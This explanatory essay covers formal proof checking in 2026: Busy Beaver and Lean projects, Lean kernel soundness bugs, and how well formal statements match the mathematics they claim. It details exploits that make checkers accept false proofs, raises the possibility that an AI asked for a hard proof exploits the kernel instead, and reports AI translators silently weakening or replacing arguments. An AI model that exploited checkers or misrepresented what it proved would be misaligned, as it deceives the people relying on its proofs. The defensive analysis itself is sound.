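One of these concerned Skelet #1, a machine that behaves chaotically for about 5.42 × 10⁵¹ steps before settling into a loop more than eight billion steps long. Shawn Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz had found this using accelerated simulation and other ideas. Ligocki remained unsure of the result for nearly five months, until mei's Coq version confirmed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits*.

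A pseudonymous newcomer, mxdys, completed the proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870 and announced it on the project's chat server on 10 May 2024. The proof, *Coq-BB5* (mxdys, 2024), combined two years of other people's work with new deciders and a new argument for Skelet #17, the last unresolved machine. Chris Xu had already written an ordinary proof for that machine, but nobody had known how to formalise it.

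The biggest surprise was that mxdys had run the whole enumeration inside Coq. Other contributors had assumed that this would be too slow, and that a formal proof would have to rely on a list of machines from outside Coq. Coq now checked both that the list was complete and that each decider was correct. Of the 181,385,789 machines, a test for simple loops, limited to 130 steps, settled 175 million. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. The old list and the validation rules became obsolete, but the proof still used most of the ideas developed under those rules.

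Nobody in the project knew who mxdys was, but they did not need to, because anyone who trusts Coq only has to read a 121-line file containing the theorem's statement and definitions. Two Coq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, confirmed that the statement meant what it should. Coq experts also looked for any attempt to exploit a bug in Coq. The proof uses one axiom, the standard one that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

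Blanchard and colleagues also report one of the project's results that Coq did not check: a halting five-state machine can leave at most 4,098 ones on the tape. They calculated this with an ordinary program that used code extracted from the Coq proof, with print statements added, and they asked for three independent reproductions. They also spent over a year writing a version of the main proof for people to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, accepted it in 2026.

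### Conditions the projects shared

The three teams knew what they were trying to prove before most of the formal work began. Scholze had named his theorem, Tao and his co-authors had finished their proof, and the Busy Beaver volunteers had a candidate value that had stood since 1989. Each team could also agree on definitions early, though this took some more work than others. A Turing machine is simple to define, while the Liquid Tensor team had to build a new theory in Lean.

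Who could help depended partly on how well the work could be divided. A volunteer could write a decider for one family of machines, or prove one lemma of the Freiman–Ruzsa paper, with little knowledge of the rest. The Liquid Tensor Experiment also had separate strands, but contributors needed to know much more advanced mathematics.

In open-ended research, people often don't know which statement is true or which definitions will be useful. A formal project can be a poor place to find out, because changing a definition may break everybody's proofs. Clausen and Scholze had worked out their theory before anyone formalised it. The Busy Beaver volunteers invented new methods during their project, but mostly in ordinary code and conversation, and the formal proof came later. If Stérin had required Coq from the start, as Tao later required Lean for the Equational Theories Project, he would probably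 have lost many of the people who found those methods.

BB(6) is closer to open-ended research. One six-state machine, Antihydra, depends on the sequence that starts at 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down (8, 12, 18, 27, 40, ...). The machine halts only if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones up to that point. Blanchard and colleagues think this almost certainly never happens, but in 2025 they knew of no proof, and more volunteers would not supply the missing idea. They predicted that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). Brady had made the same prediction about BB(5) in 1990, and bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports another large reduction in the number of unresolved six-state machines in February 2026.

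## Can the proof checker be fooled?

Coq experts who examined mxdys's Busy Beaver proof checked it for attempts to exploit bugs in Coq. This was a sensible precaution. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel that would have let it accept a proof of a false statement. Exploiting them took deliberate effort, but there are much simpler ways to write a Lean file that compiles without errors and proves nothing, even if its formal statement is exactly what the author meant.

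### Ways a green build can mislead

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build without errors. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another treats 1 as a prime number. Three of these last six files rely on misleading definitions, which no kernel can detect. The other three have faults that an automated check can find.

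| Problem | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The proof uses an extra axiom or a `sorry` | `#print axioms` |
| The proof uses `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler | `#print axioms` |
| A declaration never reached the kernel | Replaying every declaration through the kernel |
| Code in the file tampers with Lean during the build | Building in a sandbox, then checking the exported proof in a separate process |
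| The kernel has a bug | An independent checker without the same bug |
| The software underneath the kernel has a bug | A checker built on different software |

The tactic `native_decide` is for proofs by calculation. The kernel can do a calculation itself, but slowly. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it at full speed and adds the result as an axiom. This is risky because a function's compiled version may behave differently from its definition, and a single difference can produce a contradiction.

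*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes such a case, which the security company Trail of Bits found while trying out an AI code reviewer. Lean has a low-level function for extracting part of a string. If someone requests one byte at an extremely large position, the result should by definition be the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by `native_decide` that it was the phrase "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction, as does any other statement. Lean's editor displayed its blue check marks beside the theorem, but `#print axioms` listed an axiom besides the three standard ones, with `native_decide` in its name. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed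 the remaining mismatch within five days.

A file can also add a declaration without sending it to the kernel, for instance through a debugging option. One of Sonny's files did this, and the build still passed. Only replaying the proof exposed it. A replay program reads the results of the build and sends each declaration to the kernel again. The Equational Theories Project used `lean4checker` for this, and Lean now comes with a similar program, `leanchecker`.

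These checks catch accidents and crude tricks, but a malicious file could evade them by altering the kernel's memory during the build or changing what `#print axioms` displays. A tool called comparator is meant for proofs that may have been written to deceive the checker. It builds the file in a sandbox and exports the proof. It then confirms that the theorem has the statement the reader asked for and uses only permitted axioms, and runs a kernel on the exported proof in a separate process.

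A bug from July 2026 shows why the separate process matters. Patrick Hulin, working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, the exploit worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it could not fool comparator, although the next bug could.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

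The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel.

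The bug in Lean's kernel concerned inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. Here is one for trees, in which each node has a list of smaller trees as its children:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)
```

This type is nested because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. The kernel handles it by replacing `List Tree` with an auxiliary type that it generates. `List` has one parameter, the type of its elements. That parameter also appears in the auxiliary type, where the kernel checks it. But a type can also have a phantom parameter, which is not used to build its values. A phantom parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply a meaningless expression and use it to prove `False`, which by definition has no proof, and from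 that prove anything, including the Collatz conjecture.

Nobody was likely to do this by accident. When an author types a definition in the usual way, the elaborator checks these expressions and rejects bad ones. The false disproof bypassed the elaborator with code that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Unlike Lean's kernel, nanoda did check the expression, but older versions would wrongly accept it because they did not verify the names in projections. A projection extracts one component of a structure, such as the first element of a pair, and includes the name of the kind of structure it applies to. Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean.

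It is unclear how both bugs came to be in one proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

On 28 July 2026 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later, and Breitner reviewed it. In release notes dated the same day, the team acknowledged that the bug could fool comparator and urged people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The security company VulnCheck listed the bug as a medium-severity vulnerability in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*.

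De Moura emphasised that this was a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic. Ordinary proofs were therefore still sound. The risk was to people who accepted Lean files from strangers, as large open collaborations do.

### More bugs in August

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found several other mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda rejected every exploit in this first group. According to Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026, many of the bugs fixed in that release were dangerous only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. Two, including the Collatz bug, could also fool comparator when it ran without an outside checker such as nanoda.

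The Lean team published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the continuing search for bugs. By then they had fixed three more ways to prove `False`, all reported by Selsam. Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 summarise all three.

The first involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by calculation. The test never matches unequal expressions, but it can miss a match between equal ones. For example, it might match *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, but not *a* with *c*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already matched, so after comparing the first two pairs it would also match *a* with *c*. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons had come before. An OpenAI agent used this to define a type whose recursion rule behaved differently from what the kernel expected, and derived `False` from the discrepancy. The kernel now stores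 only the result for each exact pair.

Another bug let an attacker extract data from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so somebody who could do this could store the number 2 in one proof and 5 in another, and conclude that 2 = 5. To prevent this, the kernel tests whether something is a proposition before allowing the extraction. When the test could not reach an answer, it sometimes returned "no" instead of an error, and the kernel allowed the extraction. Nanoda also accepted a false proof that exploited this bug.

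The last bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs use. The runtime counts how many times a program refers to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could push it past its maximum and make the runtime free memory that the kernel was still using. The attacker could then corrupt the kernel's results. Studying the kernel's logical rules would not have revealed this bug, because the error was in how the runtime managed memory.

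In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* described an earlier fault in the runtime. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program uses memory outside the space set aside for it. The fault affected the runtime that a compression program relied on, though AI agents had written that program in Lean and proved it correct.

Lean also relies on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large integers. Some older versions of GMP give wrong answers in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases still used one of them. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026, Lean now requires a newer version. The kernel also does not compute numbers larger than 128 MB, because GMP has been tested less at that size.

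These bugs raise the possibility that an AI system asked for a difficult proof will look for a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers this theoretical so far. He wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean unless somebody had asked it to. Xena rejects two extreme views, that Lean code guarantees a result and that the soundness bug makes the code nearly worthless. A reader can learn a lot from AI-written Lean code, but only after running the right tests on it.

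### Are second checkers worth the cost?

Lean's developers (2026) had argued in June that when independent kernels give different results, they expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the Collatz case showed the opposite. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

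Paulson's objection begins with the way Lean stores proofs. Lean can save a proof term and export it to another checker. Isabelle doesn't need a proof term because it follows a design that Robin Milner developed about half a century ago, in which a theorem is a special type of data that only the kernel can create. For example, the kernel provides a function that takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". A tactic can call such functions in any order, but it has no other way to make a theorem. Once the program has produced the theorem, it can discard the steps.

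Paulson therefore regards stored proofs, or "proof objects", as a useless burden. He compared them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case the first breaks down. In the Collatz case, the stored proof didn't help. He argued that storing proofs even caused the failure, because systems that do so also tend to put too much into their kernels.

Paulson's main example is inductive types. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for them, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle instead constructs them from a few basic principles. Roughly, it defines the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains zero and, for every number in it, the next one. It then has to prove that this set exists and that people can define functions on it by recursion. Paulson compared this work to breaking rocks, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake cannot produce a false theorem. He acknowledged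 that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommended the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, defends proof terms without mentioning Paulson. Some people had suggested restricting the code that Lean files can run, so that nobody could send a bad definition to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or modify the computer's memory. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, in its own process. Proof terms make this possible, since Lean can export one and check it away from the attacker's code. De Moura also argued that checking with a second kernel still works, because the false disproof had needed a different bug in each kernel.

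Events in August, after both men had written, provide a better test than the Collatz case alone:

| Bug in Lean's official software | How other checkers did |
|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz bug) | A week-old nanoda accepted the proof because of a separate bug. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official one. |
| Selsam's first group | Nanoda caught all of them. |
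| Remembered comparisons | Nanoda caught both exploits. |
| Data extracted from proofs | Nanoda accepted the false proof. The Lean team believes lean4lean does not have the bug. |
| Overflowing counter | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. |

Paulson's claim is still true in a narrow sense, because people found these bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda rejected a submitted proof. Nobody had yet needed the protection of an independent checker, but if a dishonest contributor had found the bugs first, a project running an up-to-date nanoda would have blocked most of the attacks.

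The protection was incomplete because the checkers are not fully independent. Mario Carneiro based lean4lean's treatment of inductive types on the official kernel, so he copied the Collatz bug too. A second checker is more useful to a project if the checker's author took a different approach.

Running a proof checker on a library the size of mathlib takes modest computing resources. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests and times kernels, reported in late November 2026 that the official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time to check mathlib. Nanoda needed 16 minutes, and the fastest checker needed about one minute. Mathlib's exported proofs took up 5.9 GB, which an ordinary laptop can store.

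Paulson's criticism of large kernels has more support. Several of the August bugs also involved inductive types, which his preferred systems build outside the kernel. The Lean team has since begun to simplify the kernel's logic and is working on smaller kernels that would be easier to validate. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the counter bug, which was in the runtime.

### What changed by October

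In October 2026, Lean 4.35.0 made rechecking much easier by adding the command `lake check`, which exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox with `leanchecker` (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and another copy of the official kernel, built so that most memory corruption will stop the program instead of silently changing the answer.

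Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a complete proof of its own consistency. The AI system Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each value of the type to an element of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False` as long as the program runs as written and the set theory is consistent.

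By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as powerful as this set theory can prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something. The model follows earlier work by Carneiro and needs the additional infinite cardinals that Hales mentions. These are called inaccessible cardinals, and they are so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Many set theorists work with them routinely, and they are a much less likely source of error than a few thousand lines of new code.

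Relying on the proof that con-leche is consistent also appears circular, because the official Lean kernel checked that proof. A bug in the kernel could, in principle, have let a faulty proof through. But other kernels can check the same proof. Con-leche is one of the Arena's test cases, and nanoda and most of the other checkers accept it.

A more practical worry is that con-leche needs Lean's compiler and runtime to run, and nobody has verified them. The overflowing counter was a fault of this kind. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron uses Rust's compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such faults.

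Breitner's verified kernel, con-leche, checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. Carneiro's lean4lean may soon become another verified kernel. In August, its verification did not yet cover inductive types, and the unverified part still contained the Collatz bug. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. In October, he expected the proof to take a few more months.

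A consistency proof guarantees that a kernel won't accept a contradiction, but the kernel may still reject valid proofs or be unable to handle them. The Arena's round in late November tested 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL and Fortran, on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Con-leche made no mistakes but declined to process nine of the proofs. Lean4lean accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones. When kernels disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong, and de Moura asks users to report such cases. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, so a project needs to choose its second checker carefully.

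### Very large proofs

The new kernels arrived just as AI systems began producing much longer proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, about five times as many as mathlib, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has over 50 million. De Moura wrote in October that some people were proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

He warned that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. Lean must export the whole project, and the external kernels then check all of it. If an author changes one lemma, the existing tools cannot recheck only the parts that depend on it. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would avoid repeating most of the work.

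These limits are not absolute, since people used con-leche and other programs in November to check Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But that was one finished proof of exceptional interest, and many people were willing to spend time and computing power on it. A collaboration that changes its code many times a day would need the same assurance for every change.

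## Who checks that the formal statement says what was meant?

Running a second kernel protects against a fault in the first, but it can't help if the formal statement is wrong, because every kernel would correctly accept a valid proof of that statement. A person still has to compare the statement with the theorem it is supposed to express. This may take a minute for a claim about whole numbers, but for a theorem in modern geometry it can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions.

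### Two plausible mistakes

On Xena, Kevin Buzzard gave a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is easy to mistake for the real one, because it lacks only the requirement that the numbers be positive. This mistake is fairly harmless, since anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and will probably notice the problem with zero. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because somebody can prove it and announce the result.

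Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, constructed one deliberately. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The experiment used even numbers from 6 up and required both primes to be odd. A statement of this kind looks like this in Lean:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
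```

The last condition holds whenever p + q is at most n, though most readers would take it to mean that p + q = n. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at 0, and 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every even n from 6 up, and the "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture needs only the facts that 3 is an odd prime and that 6 ≤ n.

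Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, a version of the comparator tool, where it passed all six kernel checks. That result was correct, because the proof contained no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and the theorem it proved is true. An independent calculation then compared 3 + 3 with each of 999,998 even numbers, and the two were equal only for 6. Writing the condition as p + q = n would have avoided the problem.

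A careful reader can find this mistake because the whole statement fits on two lines. But the same subtraction could be inside a definition the statement uses, in a file the reader never opens.

### Four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions when someone says that a proof "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
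2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can do most of the work for the last three questions, although the second can require a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then temporarily gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 GB of RAM. The tools that list axioms and compare statements help with the third question, and the extra kernels that de Moura announced help with the fourth.

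Someone has to read the formal statement to answer the first question. *The Footprint Moved*, published on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, shows how different the answers to Buzzard's questions can be. In November 2026, the instances applied his questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on a standard axiom that the site had said they avoided, but these problems were easy to repair.

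Comparing the site's sentences with the Lean statements turned up more. Thirteen sentences claimed more than the files proved, and the AI agents listed another twenty possible mismatches for later. In most of those twenty, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real thing the definition stood for. Checking the proofs with more kernels would not have found any of these mismatches. The totals are only a rough guide, because this was one small site's audit of itself and AI agents did the reading.

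### How much is there to read?

Buzzard considers the first question typically easy for a Lean expert. It was easy in the Equational Theories Project, where each law took one line. It becomes hard when mathlib lacks the definitions a theorem needs.

The classification of finite simple groups is an example. It lists these groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof. Its statement takes only a few lines, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the statement means. They contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which mathlib doesn't yet have. In mid-November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic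 groups carefully.

According to Buzzard, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If somebody had made a mistake in defining the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and no proof of it would compile.

A successful proof is good evidence that nothing is missing from the list, but poor evidence that the definitions are narrow enough, because a definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. If someone defined one of the families so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the classification would be trivial.

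A conjecture has no proof to provide this evidence. Formal Conjectures, a repository run by Google DeepMind, collects Lean statements of mathematical conjectures. In November it had a pull request for the Hodge conjecture, a problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define. The statement relied on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to mathlib, which lacked definitions such as the cycle class map. To check whether those lines express the Hodge conjecture, someone has to read them or find another way to test them.

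Some mismatches are obvious once someone compares the code with the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. For example, one paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader could easily assume that it did.

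### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A formal statement can match a paper's main theorem even when the formal proof differs from the paper's. This became a subject of dispute after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. OpenAI proved that their solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted the next day on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Lean played a major role in both OpenAI's work and a separate project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

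OpenAI published a paper and a repository of Lean code that it said formalised the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differ.

They explain the general problem with a much simpler theorem, which states that if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative when x = 0. ChatGPT was supposed to turn this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead. The resulting Lean proof compiled and is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

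This follows naturally from how AI systems usually translate proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed. The system may also replace a correct argument with an easier one. When asked to formalise a proof that the trace of A² is nonnegative for any real symmetric matrix A, ChatGPT left out the change of basis that the written proof depended on.

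In one of the Navier–Stokes examples, a lemma in the paper bounds the solution of a differential equation in terms of the function F on its right-hand side. To control m derivatives of the solution, the lemma uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each extra derivative of F shrinks the bound on the wave by about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs a fifth extra derivative. Its result is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about F.

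The paper and the Lean proof also differ in how they bound a term involving pressure when comparing two possible solutions of the equations. The paper's bound depends only on one measure of the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about these operators and a different inequality.

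Neither example casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. A weaker lemma is enough if the rest of the formal proof needs nothing stronger, and people who formalise papers by hand also take easier routes when they find them. The paper's stronger lemmas may well be true, but Lean's acceptance of weaker ones doesn't prove them.

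That matters to anyone who wants to use the paper for more than its main theorem. A mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives relies on an argument that still needs an ordinary referee. Bastounis and colleagues also point out that people study proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and readers who trust a paper because of its Lean code could learn a faulty method from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to check the translation too.

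The comparison covers only two places in a long paper. The researchers used ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, which took about three minutes per example, and then spent much longer checking them by hand. They expect OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations to contain similar mismatches but haven't examined it in the same detail.

### Can a program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a piece of mathematics has a faithful translation. Their argument concerns definitions that may not define anything.

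For a polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 with whole-number coefficients, let N be the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and let r = 1/(N + 1). A textbook might then remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is elementary algebra if r exists. But r doesn't exist for the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, because every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no N.

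An AI system can still produce Lean code that compiles. Lean's `sInf` gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, but it has to return something even when the set is empty, so it returns 0. The code therefore sets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. A faithful translator would have refused to translate the remark. A more cautious author could use `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists.

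According to the theorem, if there are at least nine variables x₁, …, xₖ, no program can decide for every such polynomial whether N exists. This holds even if the program can consult an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. For any particular n, the oracle could determine whether the equation has a solution. But if there is a solution for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the program would have to keep trying larger values and might never establish that N doesn't exist. Adding more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition makes the problem harder still, without limit.

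The theorem rules out a translator that always either gives a faithful translation or correctly says that none exists. A translator could still sometimes answer "I don't know", or ask the author to prove that N exists before going on. The theorem also doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. The difficult polynomials encode the behaviour of arbitrary computer programs, whereas mathematicians writing ordinary papers usually show that an object exists before using it.

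Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean is more informative about current practice. In spring 2026 it announced a library of 45,000 Lean declarations in about 500,000 lines. Lean users soon criticised the library in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one there without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the project had succeeded only with results already in mathlib. Meta's researchers had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI systems. McCarthy and Nugent each described only one part of the library, so their comments don't give an error rate for the whole.

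### Making statements easier to check

The best protection is to state a theorem entirely with definitions that experts have already reviewed. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in mathlib before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the code. But mathlib's reviewers already have more work than they can handle, and a mistake in a shared definition would affect every later theorem that used it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcomed a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but opposed calls to do it as quickly as possible, warning that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

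It also helps to separate what people must read from what the computer can check. An author puts the theorem's statement in a short challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a person approves the statement. The proof goes in a second file, which can be any length, and Comparator checks that it proves exactly the approved statement. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommended a similar arrangement to newcomers who were using AI to write Lean proofs and might not know the pitfalls. However, a short challenge file for the finite simple groups would still depend on those 5,600 lines of definitions.

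Authors can test such definitions by proving facts that should follow from them, as the Liquid Tensor team did. For the Goldbach example, a good test would be to prove that any p and q satisfying the final condition add up to n. The proof would fail at n = 20, where 3 and 3 satisfy the condition but add up to 6. They could also prove that the Lean version of the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. Passing a test doesn't prove that a definition is right, though. Two different finite simple groups have 20,160 elements, so checking the size alone would not distinguish them.

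Collections of conjectures let many people and AI systems work from the same statement. Because they share it before anyone has a proof, it is harder for somebody to change it later to fit what they managed to prove. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested AI agents on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and the best agent resolved nine on its own. Such a result counts only if the formal statement matches the intended problem. When an agent resolves a famous conjecture in a few lines, the first thing to check is whether the formal statement contains a mistake, such as failing to exclude zero.

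In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry that combines several of these ideas. The Lean FRO developed it with ICARM, an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, and it opened for submissions in August 2026. Tao tested the process with a formal proof of Sendov's conjecture, which concerns the roots of polynomials. Each submission is a fixed version of a GitHub repository containing a challenge file, a proof and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the challenge file, and a large language model assesses whether the description appears to match the formal statement. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments.

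Palomar's template for authors restricts what a challenge file may import. The file may use only Lean itself, mathlib, Tau Ceti and a library called CSLib, and the registry prominently flags the last two because they add to what a reader has to trust. The proof may use almost any other code. Authors must also state how their work relates to its sources, using labels such as `formalizes`, `adapts` and `independently-proves`, which lets them disclose that a Lean proof differs from the published one.

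The language model's comparison is the least reliable part of the process. Tao notes that it is non-deterministic, so the same submission might pass once and fail another time. ChatGPT found the extra derivative in OpenAI's lemma, but the researchers had already told it which lemma worried them. In Meta's project, AI checks missed errors that Lean users quickly found. A language model can help a person find mismatches, but when it finds none, that is weak evidence that there are none.

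Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal, and its template warns that passing the Comparator check does not show that a formalization is faithful to its source. The model compares the formal statement with the author's description, which may cover less than the paper. An author could submit the code that accompanies OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture, accurately describe it as a proof of Corollary 5.4, and pass. A reader of the paper would still have to notice that Corollary 5.4 is not the main theorem.

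## What happens to human review when AI writes the proofs?

In 2026 AI systems began writing Lean code far faster than people could review it. Anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can still let the kernel check the proof, however long it is. But reviewers for a shared library such as mathlib have to read the code as well as the statements, and they were already short of time. In response, Lean users are planning separate libraries for AI-written code and testing whether AI can do some of the reviewing. Critics of the whole approach argue that a proof nobody has read adds little to what mathematicians know.

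### An AI system finishes the sphere-packing project

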